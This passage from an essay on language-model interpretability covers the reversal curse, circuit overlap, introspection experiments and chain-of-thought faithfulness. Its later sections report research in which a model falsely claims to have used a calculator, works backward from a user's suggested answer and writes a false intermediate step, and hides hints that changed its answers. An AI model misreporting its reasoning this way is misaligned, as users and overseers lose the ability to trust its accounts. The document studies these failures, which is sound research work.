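A model can also answer a question about a fact but fail to answer the reverse question. Berglund and colleagues (2023) called this the reversal curse. *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) summarizes their finding that GPT-4 correctly answered questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79% of the time, but reverse questions such as "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" only 33% of the time.

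Fame could explain some of this difference, since far more text is about Tom Cruise than about his mother. Berglund and colleagues therefore trained models on 1,000 invented statements, including one that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The models answered almost perfectly when the question followed the order of the statement, but only 7% of their answers were correct when it reversed the order. For these reversed questions, the models gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

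Geva and colleagues found that early layers add a subject's associations to the residual stream at the subject's position. Training on a sentence that begins with "Uriah Hawthorne" teaches the model to predict the title *Abyssal Melodies* from the name, but may do little to store the name among the title's associations. If so, the model fails the reverse question because it has nothing to retrieve, not because one pathway lacks access to information in another.

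Zhang also describes a study by Allen-Zhu and Li that fits this explanation. They trained a small model on biographies, and it correctly answered fewer than 10% of questions about new people unless the researchers had extensively rewritten, reordered or translated the training text. How a model can use a fact therefore seems to depend on the forms in which the fact appeared in training.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and these percentages are no guide to current models. But the results on Japanese birth years show a related problem in models from 2024 and 2025. Event dates could be affected too, so a model might be able to date an obscure treaty but not name the treaty from its date.

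### The split-brain argument

Zhang mainly examines the gap between explaining a procedure and carrying it out. In the opening example, Claude Sonnet 4 claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and that subtracting 9.9 from 9.11 gives 0.21 (the correct result is −0.79). Yet it could explain how to compare decimals, and it used the same two numbers correctly as an example. Zhang calls this "computational split-brain syndrome" and compares it to the condition of patients who can describe an action but can't perform it.

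The argument has three premises:

1. **Representation:** The model learns one representation of a token from all the contexts in which it appears. A string such as 9.11 therefore keeps its associations with dates and software versions, and the model doesn't reliably treat it as a number.
2. **Computation:** Attention can only combine what it reads, so the MLPs have to produce the result of a calculation. They can't carry out exact symbolic operations, so training fills them with stored patterns instead.
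3. **Training:** Predicting the next token treats "how to multiply" and "what is 23 × 17" as unrelated pieces of text, so nothing makes the model use its explanation to guide its calculation.

The first two premises are meant to explain why calculations fail, and the third why knowing the rule doesn't help. Zhang concludes that larger models of the same type will have the same problem.

#### Are the first two premises right?

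Zhang tested the first premise on Llama 2 7B. The model continued "9.11 is a" with words such as "day" and "tragedy", and "9.9 is a" with words such as "number" and "decimal". In its initial representations, 10 was much closer to 1 (a distance of 0.20) than to 9 (0.55).

This is weak evidence that the model can't treat 9.11 as a number, because nothing in the prompt indicates that it is one. Llama 2 also splits numbers into single digits, so it has no single initial representation of 9.11, and its representations of 10 and 1 are similar because the two numbers share a digit. Models also process these initial representations further, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that other models arrange numbers in a helix.

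The second premise is partly right. For 43 × 78 = 3354, Zhang argues that attention can't create a representation of 3354 from those of 43 and 78, so the MLPs have to do it. Circuit studies also find that MLPs do most of the arithmetic. But attention applies learned matrices to its input, so its output isn't limited to averages of that input. And although an MLP of the kind Zhang analyzes can't multiply exactly over all numbers, it only has to give the right token the highest score within some range.

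Zhang also mistakenly claims that multiplication lies outside TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, and that a single forward pass therefore can't do it. Multiplying two whole numbers is a standard example of a problem in TC⁰. Bai and colleagues taught a two-layer network to multiply, which also suggests that models struggle with multiplication because of their training rather than their architecture.

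The experiment behind the second premise measured how closely each layer's activity resembled that of the last layer. The similarity rose gradually from about 0.07 to 0.48, which Zhang interprets as a sign of stored patterns rather than an algorithm. But every layer adds to the residual stream, so an exact algorithm spread over several layers could produce the same gradual rise.

#### Does the evidence show separate pathways?

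Zhang wrote 250 arithmetic problems in three forms: an explanation of the procedure, an equation such as "56 × 76 = 4256", and a worded result, such as a sentence about a worker who makes 56 parts a day for 76 days. Llama 2 7B's representations of the explanations were far from those of the equations and worded results, which were closer to each other.

The separate clusters show that the model represents the three forms differently, but the texts also differ in wording and purpose. Recipes and restaurant reviews would probably form separate clusters too, even if both mentioned the same dishes. A more serious problem is that the equations already included the answer. The model only had to read "4256", so the experiment didn't record what happens when the model multiplies. It also didn't include an intervention, so it can't show that information fails to pass between explanation and calculation.

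Zhang's claim about training is plausible in a weaker form. Next-token prediction doesn't require a model's explanations to agree with its calculations, but it can reward agreement. Textbooks often state a method and then work through an example, and a model that used the method would better predict the numbers in the example. Experiments would be needed to find out how much this happens.

The evidence therefore supports a gap in behavior, much like potemkin understanding, but leaves open whether separate pathways cause it. A better test would locate the components a model needs for multiplying and those it needs for explaining multiplication, then disable each group in turn. Nobody seems to have published this test, but researchers have compared the components behind other pairs of tasks.

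### How much circuits overlap

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compares circuits for ten main tasks in five open models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Half of the tasks test the form of language, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet". The others test reasoning or knowledge, such as naming a country's capital.

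For each task, they looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance while all other connections carried activity from a different prompt. These circuits were small. The one for matching verbs to subjects used 0.71% of the connections on average, and a task about the colors of objects used 3%. The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If the circuits have $a$ and $b$ connections and share $s$ of them, this is

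$$\text{overlap} = \frac{s}{a+b-s}.$$

The last column of the table translates this into the number of shared connections if both circuits had 100:

| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Shared connections |
|---|---|---|
| Any two tasks (median) | 0.11 | 20 |
| Two tasks about the form of language (median) | 0.15 | 26 |
| Two tasks about keeping track of people or objects (average) | 0.27 | 43 |
| Naming a country's capital, and naming a capital's country | 0.43 | 60 |

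Two circuits that each contained a random 2% of the connections would have an overlap of only about 0.01, so these circuits share far more than chance would explain. Most of the shared connections are between MLPs, and every MLP layer is part of every circuit. Hanna and colleagues call this the MLP backbone. When they excluded the connections common to all the circuits, the circuits shrank by half or more, but the median overlap fell only to 0.10.

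They also studied simple arithmetic in Llama 3 8B. The arithmetic circuit overlapped little with any other they studied, including the one for completing "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a later year, although both tasks involve numbers.

Two circuits can share some connections without either being able to perform the other's task. Hanna and colleagues tested each circuit on the other tasks and scored it on a scale where 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance when everything is corrupted. The median score was 0.11 between language-form tasks, 0.14 between tasks about reasoning or knowledge, and 0.05 or less when the circuit came from one group and the task from the other.

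Separate circuits seem ordinary given these results, since even two grammar tasks share only about a quarter of their connections. Finding little overlap between explaining multiplication and multiplying would therefore not reveal a special split. The study also measures whether tasks reuse the same parts, not whether one pathway passes information to another, which can happen even when the two share no parts.

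Of all the pairs, the two directions of the capitals fact had the most similar circuits. A model can therefore use much of the same circuit for both questions and still store a fact in only one direction, which helps to interpret the reversal curse. An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, and different neurons can store different facts. Hanna and colleagues found generally low overlap when they compared individual neurons.

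### What an attribution graph can miss

An attribution graph with no connection between two pathways may seem to show that they don't share information, but there are several ways for a connection to be missing:

- Pruning removes weak influences, but many weak influences can add up to a strong one.
- The correction terms have no readable label, so two pathways could both depend on information that the graph doesn't identify.
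- With attention held fixed, the graph leaves out any effect that one pathway has on where a later layer looks.
- The replacement model may divide one concept into several features. "Yellow" in a description and "yellow" in a true-or-false question could then appear as different features, even if the original model represents them in almost the same way.

To claim that two questions about bananas use unconnected mechanisms, researchers also have to compare at least two graphs, one for each prompt. Any of these gaps could be the reason the graphs have no feature in common.

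Interventions provide better evidence, as they did for 36+59, but they show separation only for the information the researchers changed. Sharing is easier to show, because one successful swap is enough. Haiku uses the "_6 + _9" feature in sums, tables and citations, so at least some pathways share parts across very different texts.

### A shared space inside the model

A model also has to share information internally when it combines two facts in one forward pass. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it has to get from webs to spiders and from spiders to eight, without writing "spider". Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied how Claude models do this and argue that the models have a small shared space where one process can leave a result for many others to use. The term "global workspace"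 comes from a neuroscience theory about how information becomes available for reasoning and speech, and the researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

#### What the researchers measured

Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, ranks words by how strongly a layer's activity disposes the model to say them, either immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$, it uses an average over 1,000 prompts:

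$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

The fraction describes how a small change in the residual stream at position $t$ would affect its final state at the same or a later position, $t'$. Multiplying a layer's activity by $J_\ell$ and converting the result into a score for each token gives a list of words. Because of the averaging, the list reflects what the activity tends to make the model say in general, not just in the current prompt.

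For the prompt about webs, "spider" appeared in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced its direction with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. On 50 similar prompts, such swaps produced the expected answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The animal swap might have worked only because the "ant" direction contains some "6". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by about 17% of its depth, so the model seems to use the animal before it has worked out the number of legs.

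A single swap, replacing France with China in the middle layers, changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. This is evidence against a strict version of the banana claim, in which every question about a thing has its own isolated pathway. But across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength. Swaps between countries were the most reliable.

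#### What lies outside it

The shared space, which the researchers call the J-space, accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity. They split the representation of each unspoken intermediate concept, such as the spider, into a part inside this space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the much larger outside part did so on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers kept the concept from re-entering the shared space.

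Other tasks hardly depend on the shared space. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 received a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the shared space. In another, the model received text with lines of a fixed width, and they replaced every count in the forties with one in the sixties:

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
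| Name an author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
| State the line's width | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the width in words | F | S |
| Continue the text with line breaks | Breaks in about the right place | Unchanged |

The model must have information about the language and the line width to continue the texts correctly, but changing the copy of that information in the shared space affects only how the model answers questions about it, not how it continues the text. This is much better evidence than Zhang's clusters that a model can use different pathways to do something and to talk about it. The results were similar across eight passages for language and eleven for line width.

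However, the model can bring information into the shared space on demand. Numbers for the line width appeared there when a question required them, but not when the model only had to continue the text. Gurnee and colleagues haven't identified the mechanism and can't predict in general which tasks will need the shared space.

Another experiment suppressed the ten most active directions at each position across a range of layers. At the strongest setting, accuracy on questions that combine two facts fell almost to zero, while accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment judgments barely changed. The J-space therefore seems to matter most when one step has to pass its result to another.

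#### Numbers in the shared space

Arithmetic with several steps seems to use the shared space in this way. Opus 4.5 correctly answered 49 when given (4+17)×2+7, and the J-lens showed 21 in the middle layers, then 42, and finally 49, the order the calculation requires. Sonnet 4.5 could work out 3²−2 while copying an unrelated sentence, and the J-lens showed "nine" and then "seven". But the models had difficulty with a multi-step problem when they also had to hold another concept at the same time.

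The swapping experiments gave their weakest results for individual numbers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the shared space, or that its working representation of a number may differ from the direction for the number's name. The helix is one candidate for this working representation.

All the main experiments used Anthropic's models, whose internal activity outsiders can't examine. Hugging Face's *J-Space* applies the lens to an open model, but only on a small example. The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, and a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them.

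This limitation is especially important for sums such as 36+59. The lens could detect 95, which has a short name, but "near 92", "ends in 5" and "something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9" do not correspond to single tokens. The lens would probably miss these intermediate results even if they were available throughout the network, so failing to find them would not show that they are unavailable.

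## Explanations given after the answer

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95 for 36+59, it replied that it had added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3+5+1=9). They asked this after the model had answered, so the question could not have changed the calculation. They had also traced the sum in a bare prompt, "calc: 36+59=". Because the model might have used a different method in conversation, they made an attribution graph for the 95 in this exchange too, and found the same set of features as in the bare prompt.

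| What the model said | What the graph contains |
|---|---|
| It added the ones, 6+9=15 | Features for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which lead to "ends in 5" |
| It carried the 1 | No separate step for a carry |
| It added the tens, 3+5+1=9 | Features for the rough size of each number, which lead to "near 92" |

The model described a valid way to add, but it did not produce this answer that way. The description is correct about combining the 6 and the 9 but wrong about the tens, and it leaves out the rough estimate.

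The same explanation, "I added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens", might be more accurate for Llama 3, which seems to have a separate circuit for each digit. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that other components handle the carry. If so, the explanation would describe what Llama does fairly well, though not necessarily in the right order. But if Llama had copied the sentence from textbooks, it would be accurate only by luck.

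This mismatch matters most when the answer is wrong. Suppose a model answers 85 and, when the user objects, apologizes for forgetting to carry the 1. That explanation would make sense for a pupil, who would get 8 tens by adding 3+5 without the carry. But a model that adds like Haiku could get 85 from a poor rough estimate, and then the apology would misdescribe the error.

### A false account, a lie or a justification

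Haiku's reply is false as a report of what happened in the network, but nothing in the published work suggests that it is a lie. To lie, the model would need to have some representation of its real method and describe a different one in order to mislead. Anthropic writes that Claude seems to be unaware of its own strategy. This is plausible but goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the published graph shows how the model produced the answer, not how it produced the explanation.

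The reply may also be a justification of the answer rather than a report of how the model computed it. People often ask "How did you get that?", especially in a classroom, to have someone show that an answer is right, and the carry method does show that 36+59 is 95.

A model that has memorized that 20 July 1969 was a Sunday could still justify the answer with a calculation. The year began on a Wednesday, 20 July came 200 days after 1 January, and 200 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7, so counting four days on from Wednesday gives Sunday. Every step is correct, and a user could check it, but the model would have done none of this calculation before answering.

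A tester can make the request less ambiguous by asking separately for a proof that 95 is right and a description of what the network did. If the model gives the carry method both times, it is harder to argue that the second reply is only a justification of the answer.

### Learning to add and learning to explain

Anthropic's researchers explain the mismatch by how models learn. Their argument goes roughly like this:

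1. A model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people have written.
2. It learns to calculate within a forward pass because training rewards correct predictions, whatever method produces them.
3. Nothing in training has to make the explanation match the method.

A model can therefore give a fluent and mathematically correct explanation that has little to do with how it calculated the answer. Lindsey and colleagues state this as fact, while Anthropic's shorter public account says only that the mismatch "may reflect" these two kinds of learning.

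The claim about imitation is plausible, since Haiku's reply could have come from any school textbook. But nobody seems to have traced its source, and developers also train chatbots on conversations, which could shape their explanations. One could test the claim by training two small models on the same sums, one with explanations that use carrying and the other with explanations that round 59 up to 60, add it to 36 and subtract 1. If the claim is right, the models should explain addition differently even if they add in the same way.

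There is better evidence that models develop their own methods of calculation. One is the rotation of number helices, which Kantamneni and Tegmark call the "Clock" algorithm and which schools don't teach as a way to add. A network can also learn to add without any explanations. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) mentions a one-layer network that Quirke and Barez built. It learned five-digit addition but failed on rare sums such as 77778+22222, where a carry cascades through four digits. Researchers have since found unusual methods in models trained on ordinary text, including Haiku.

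Anthropic goes too far in suggesting that models learn mental arithmetic without any hints from people. Written steps helped Bai and colleagues' network learn to multiply, so human explanations in ordinary training text could also influence how a model calculates.

The last claim is the weakest, because it is only that training *need not* connect explanations with calculations. Some kinds of training might still connect them. If they do, models should be able to report at least some facts about their own processing that they couldn't have learned from text about people.

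### Can models report on their own processing?

Anyone can write a plausible account of how to add 36+59, so plausibility alone does not show that a model is introspecting. Researchers disagree about what else is needed. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comşa and Shanahan count an accurate description of an internal state as introspection if that state helped cause the description. In one example, a model seemed to work out its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens, from text it had written. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) objects that an outsider could do the same by reading the text, and argues that a model introspects only if it can report more than an outsider could with the same method.

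#### Predicting their own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, compared models with outsiders directly. They asked models about answers they would give in hypothetical situations. For example, a model had to say whether it would continue a number sequence with an even or an odd number, without writing the number first. They trained each model on 30,000 questions about its own behavior, and trained a second model on the same number of questions about the first. Both then made predictions on new kinds of tasks:

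| Model to predict | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Before this training, GPT-4o's accuracy was only 32.6%, and the models did little better than always guessing the most common answer. In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They didn't train it on any predictions about its new behavior, but its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. This makes it less likely that GPT-4o had simply memorized facts about itself.

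The advantage had limits. Models couldn't predict the length of a long reply or the main character of a story they would write. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama at predicting whether a user's challenge or hint would change Llama's answer (76.5% versus 74.5%).

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a general problem with such comparisons. Two models may differ in their training data or in what they learn easily, and this alone could make one better at predicting itself. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) nevertheless reports that newer frontier models have privileged access to their own "policies" (how they tend to behave), although their performance doesn't easily transfer between models or tasks.

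Even if the advantage is real, it is weak evidence that a model can explain its arithmetic. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict a property of its answer by internally simulating the answer and then identifying the property. A model could predict this way that its answer to 36+59 would be odd without any information about how it would arrive at 95.

#### Detecting an injected concept

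*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether models can report on an internal state that a researcher has put there. Lindsey recorded a model's activity on prompts such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern for dust. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought. To succeed, the model had to say that it detected one before it used the word "dust", and it had to name the concept.

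Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the layer and strength that worked best. The production models reported no injections in 100 trials without one. Injecting a concept at this strength also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain the result. Models that had only the initial training on text succeeded no more often than they gave false alarms, so later training seems to matter.

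Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's description of its state must be accurate, and it must depend causally on that state. The state must influence the description internally, not through the model reading its own output. Finally, the model must represent that it is in that state, rather than merely being inclined to say a word such as "dust". The experiments provide only indirect evidence for the last condition.

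Haiku's explanation of 36+59 fails the first condition. A similar explanation from Llama might meet that condition but fail the second, if Llama would have given the same explanation whatever method it used.

#### Sceptical replies

A model might detect that something is odd without detecting a change to its own activity. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* with a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the model's activity alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B passed a version of Lindsey's original test with few false alarms, but they also often reported an injection in the gaslight condition. When the models could choose between a manipulated prompt, manipulated activity and no manipulation, they couldn't reliably tell the two manipulations apart.

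Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, and they don't conclude that models are incapable of introspection. But their result shows that a correct "yes" in Lindsey's test can have a less interesting cause than introspection. It is harder to explain how a model names the concept if it has only a general sense that something is wrong, but Lederman and Mahowald argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) that models detect an anomaly without being able to identify the injected concept.

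*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies components inside the network that influence whether a model reports an intervention and which position it names. This is some evidence that the changed activity affects the report.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports the most thorough negative result, based on more than 78,000 measurements of eight open models with up to 15 billion weights. Ferrara altered a model's activity in some runs but not others, and asked the model whether anything had changed. Some of these questions came after the model had finished its task, as in the conversation about 36+59. No model did better than chance. The pooled score was 0.5007, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

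However, probes on the activity of two of the models detected whether Ferrara had intervened, with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, and probes on the last layer before the answer made no errors. A model trained to report such changes classified all 200 test runs correctly. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same answer about whether anything had changed, but its confidence in that answer was lower after a real intervention. This resembles the carry errors that probes could sometimes correct, where the activity also contained information missing from the answer.

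It is unclear why these models failed when Singh and colleagues' models could at least detect that something was unusual. The models that succeeded were larger, with 32 and 70 billion weights, but the prompts and interventions also differed.

#### Training models to explain themselves

If models don't report on their own processing by default, developers could train them to do so. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used existing interpretability methods to produce explanations of Llama 3.1 8B and trained copies of the model to reproduce them. The copies had to describe what kind of text activates a feature and predict what happens when researchers replace some of the model's internal activity, or whether removing part of the prompt, such as a hint, would change the answer.

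The table gives results for the first of these tasks. The middle column shows how well the descriptions matched existing labels for features that weren't in the training examples. For the last column, the models described the whole residual stream at one position, and the score reflects how well the description predicted where similar activity would occur. Both scores are out of 100.

| Model giving the explanation | Features | Whole residual stream |
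|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Llama 3.1 8B explained itself better than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B explained it, which Li and colleagues take as evidence of privileged access. But its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, explained it equally well. The advantage may therefore come from having internal representations similar to those of the model being explained, a similarity that is greatest when a model explains itself. Training also helped much less with the whole residual stream, where the untrained model already scored 43.3.

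Another reason the task is easier than explaining a calculation is that the researchers gave the trained copy the feature to describe, whereas Haiku would have had to pick out the relevant features from its own earlier activity. Haiku might also lack convenient words for those features, since people rarely say that a sum is "near 92 and ends in 5".

In an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025), which Singh and colleagues summarize, models came closer to explaining their answers. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different factors, and the models could report those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have copied their reports from human explanations. But they may have learned the weights as facts about themselves, without observing any particular decision. Either way, learning to decide and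 learning to report aren't always as separate as Anthropic's argument suggests.

There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on arithmetic. Researchers could train a model on some three-digit sums until it memorizes them, use interventions to confirm that it recalls those answers and calculates others, and then ask how it got each one. If its explanations describe carrying the 1 for both recalled and calculated answers, they don't depend on the method it used.

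### Translating the activity into words

Researchers can also try to get an explanation from the model's internal activity without asking the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic developed a natural language autoencoder, which uses two modified copies of a model. One turns a piece of internal activity into a short English description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. For three Claude models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, the reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activity.

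Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can produce a good reconstruction without being true, as long as it contains enough information to identify the activity. For 36+59, the description "about to give the sum of 36 and 59" might be enough, even though it doesn't explain how the model adds, because the second copy could work out much of the rest.

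Interventions can partly check whether a description of a model's activity is accurate. In one case, the description of Claude's activity at a line break in a poem included a plan to end the next line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed the activity from both versions and added the difference between the reconstructions to the model's activity. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such tests can show that a state influences the output, but point out that several descriptions of the state may predict the same change.

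### The human parallel

People also give wrong explanations of their own behavior. Singh and colleagues cite Nisbett and Wilson's classic 1977 paper on verbal reports about mental processes for the finding that people often make up such explanations. Ferrara mentions experiments in which researchers secretly replaced what a person had chosen with something else, and the person failed to notice.

Lindsey inserted the unrelated word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. But when Lindsey added the pattern for bread to the model's activity before the word appeared, it accepted the word as intentional. The model's answer therefore depended on its earlier activity as well as on the text. This is one of the better reasons to think that an explanation given after an answer could draw on traces of the calculation.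 However, a model that can tell whether it meant to give a particular answer may still be unable to tell how it reached it.

The parallel with people is limited. Someone who adds 36 and 59 on paper and then says "I carried the 1" is usually right, because they learned the method and the explanation together. The findings about people's made-up explanations mostly concern why they made a judgment or choice, not how they did a written sum. Ferrara points out that researchers can set a specific representation in a model and ask the model about it, which they can't do with a person's brain, so claims about what models can report don't have to rest on an analogy with people.

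## Reasoning written before the answer, and calculation handed to code

An explanation can help a model produce an answer only if the model writes it before the answer, because each result in the explanation then becomes input to the forward passes that follow.

### One sum, both ways

A model that answers immediately is likely to struggle with 4768+5237. The tens, hundreds and thousands columns each add up to 9, so a carry from the units would pass through all three. The answer begins with 10 if the units produce a carry and with 9 if they don't, and the model has to choose before it has written anything about the units.

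If it writes the working first, it never has to look ahead:

| Column | What the model adds | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 8+7 | 15, so 5 and carry 1 |
| Tens | 6+3, plus the carried 1 | 10, so 0 and carry 1 |
| Hundreds | 7+2, plus the carried 1 | 10, so 0 and carry 1 |
| Thousands | 4+5, plus the carried 1 | 10 |

Each row is a small sum that the model can probably recall. In the tens row, it reads the carried 1 from the text instead of estimating it from the columns to the right. Finally, it puts the pieces in reverse order, which gives 10,005.

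Now suppose the model answers first, misses the carry from the units and writes 9,995. Any explanation it gives comes too late to change that answer, which is now part of the model's input. It might work through the columns correctly, reach 10,005 and contradict itself, much as the chatbots did when asked whether 2027 was next year. Or it might leave out the carry and write that 6 and 3 make 9, which fits the wrong answer.

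Writing out the reasoning helps most when a problem has several steps. *PAL* compares direct answers with written reasoning for Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Written reasoning raised accuracy from 44.0% to 95.9% on a set of word problems that take several operations, but lowered it slightly, from 93.1% to 91.9%, on problems that take only one.

For newer models, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how many steps a model can chain together. The prompt contained a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. The researchers then named some of the words, and the model had to add up their numbers. This requires no planning and no outside knowledge. Without written steps, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers. With them, the longest sums that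 models got right at least 80% of the time were far longer:

| Model | Numbers added in one reply |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

The researchers acknowledge that a network could in theory add many of these numbers in parallel. The failures without written steps therefore show only what these models had learned to do in a forward pass.

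### Three traced calculations

A model that writes its working first doesn't necessarily use it. Anthropic describes three calculations in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote steps before its answer, and the attribution graphs for them look very different:

| Problem | What the model wrote | What the graph contained |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of 0.64 | Steps leading to 0.8 | Features for the square root of 64, leading to 8 |
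| cos(23423) | A value it claimed to have got from a calculator | No sign of a calculation |
| cos(23423), with a suggested final answer | A cosine of 0.8 | Features that worked backward from the suggested answer |

In the first case the steps were faithful, because the model used the intermediate result it wrote down. Faithful steps can still leave things out. The model probably recalled that the square root of 64 is 8, and no written step could show that recall. Similarly, "6 and 9 make 15" can be a faithful step in an addition even though it leaves out the lookup features that produced the 15.

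In the second case the model had no calculator, and it seems to have guessed. Anthropic calls this "bullshitting", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for giving an answer without caring whether it is true. The graph is incomplete, so it may not show some of the model's calculation. For example, the cosine of a random number is more likely to be close to 1 or −1 than to 0, and the model could have used this to choose more likely digits.

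In the third prompt, the user gave a hint, claiming to have worked out the whole problem by hand and got 4. The step after the cosine was to multiply by 5, so a cosine of 4/5, or 0.8, would give the user's answer. The graph showed this backward calculation, with both the suggested 4 and the 5 influencing the result. When the researchers suppressed the features for either number, or for dividing by 5, the model moved away from 0.8. The true cosine is about 0.755 (with the angle in radians), so the model wrote a false intermediate result that led to the answer it had been given.

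The researchers also varied the suggested answer. For the cosine, the model's working consistently ended at whatever number they suggested. For the square root, the model always found that the root of 64 was 8 and reached the correct answer, despite some second-guessing. This test is useful because anyone can run it without access to the model's internals, by giving a model the same problem with several different suggestions and checking whether the steps change to match.

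These are three examples from one model, and the researchers chose prompts where they already had a good idea of what they would find. The graphs also don't show why the model attended to the hint, because the method holds attention fixed.

### Hints missing from the reasoning

Larger studies use hints without looking inside the network. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. In an early version of this test in 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that hints such as a suggestion from a supposed expert could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning.

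Later reasoning models also leave out hints. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young ran similar tests on 12 open models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

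The acknowledgment rate was 53.9% for hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with people, lower than for most other kinds of hint. A user gives this kind of hint by writing "I got 85" below a sum.

A keyword search found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. A simpler explanation is that final answers are shorter and leave out many other things too. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will miss most of these influences.

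The exact percentages are not very reliable. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 replies gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart, so comparing figures from different studies is risky. Rates can also vary greatly with the type of hint. In a study of logic puzzles by Cornish and Rogers, which Young summarizes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

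*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a more basic objection to these tests, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. If a user suggests option B, the model may consider B first because of the suggestion, find a good argument for it and write that argument down. The argument may have led to the answer even though the text doesn't explain why the model started with B. A model may also mention a hint that didn't influence it. Hint tests are therefore better at showing that an explanation is incomplete than at showing that its steps played no part in reaching the answer.

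*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that about a quarter of the papers it surveyed explicitly treated the chain of thought as a way to interpret a model. It recommends against relying on written reasoning for this without further checks, such as intervening on the model's internal activity.

### The same question in reverse

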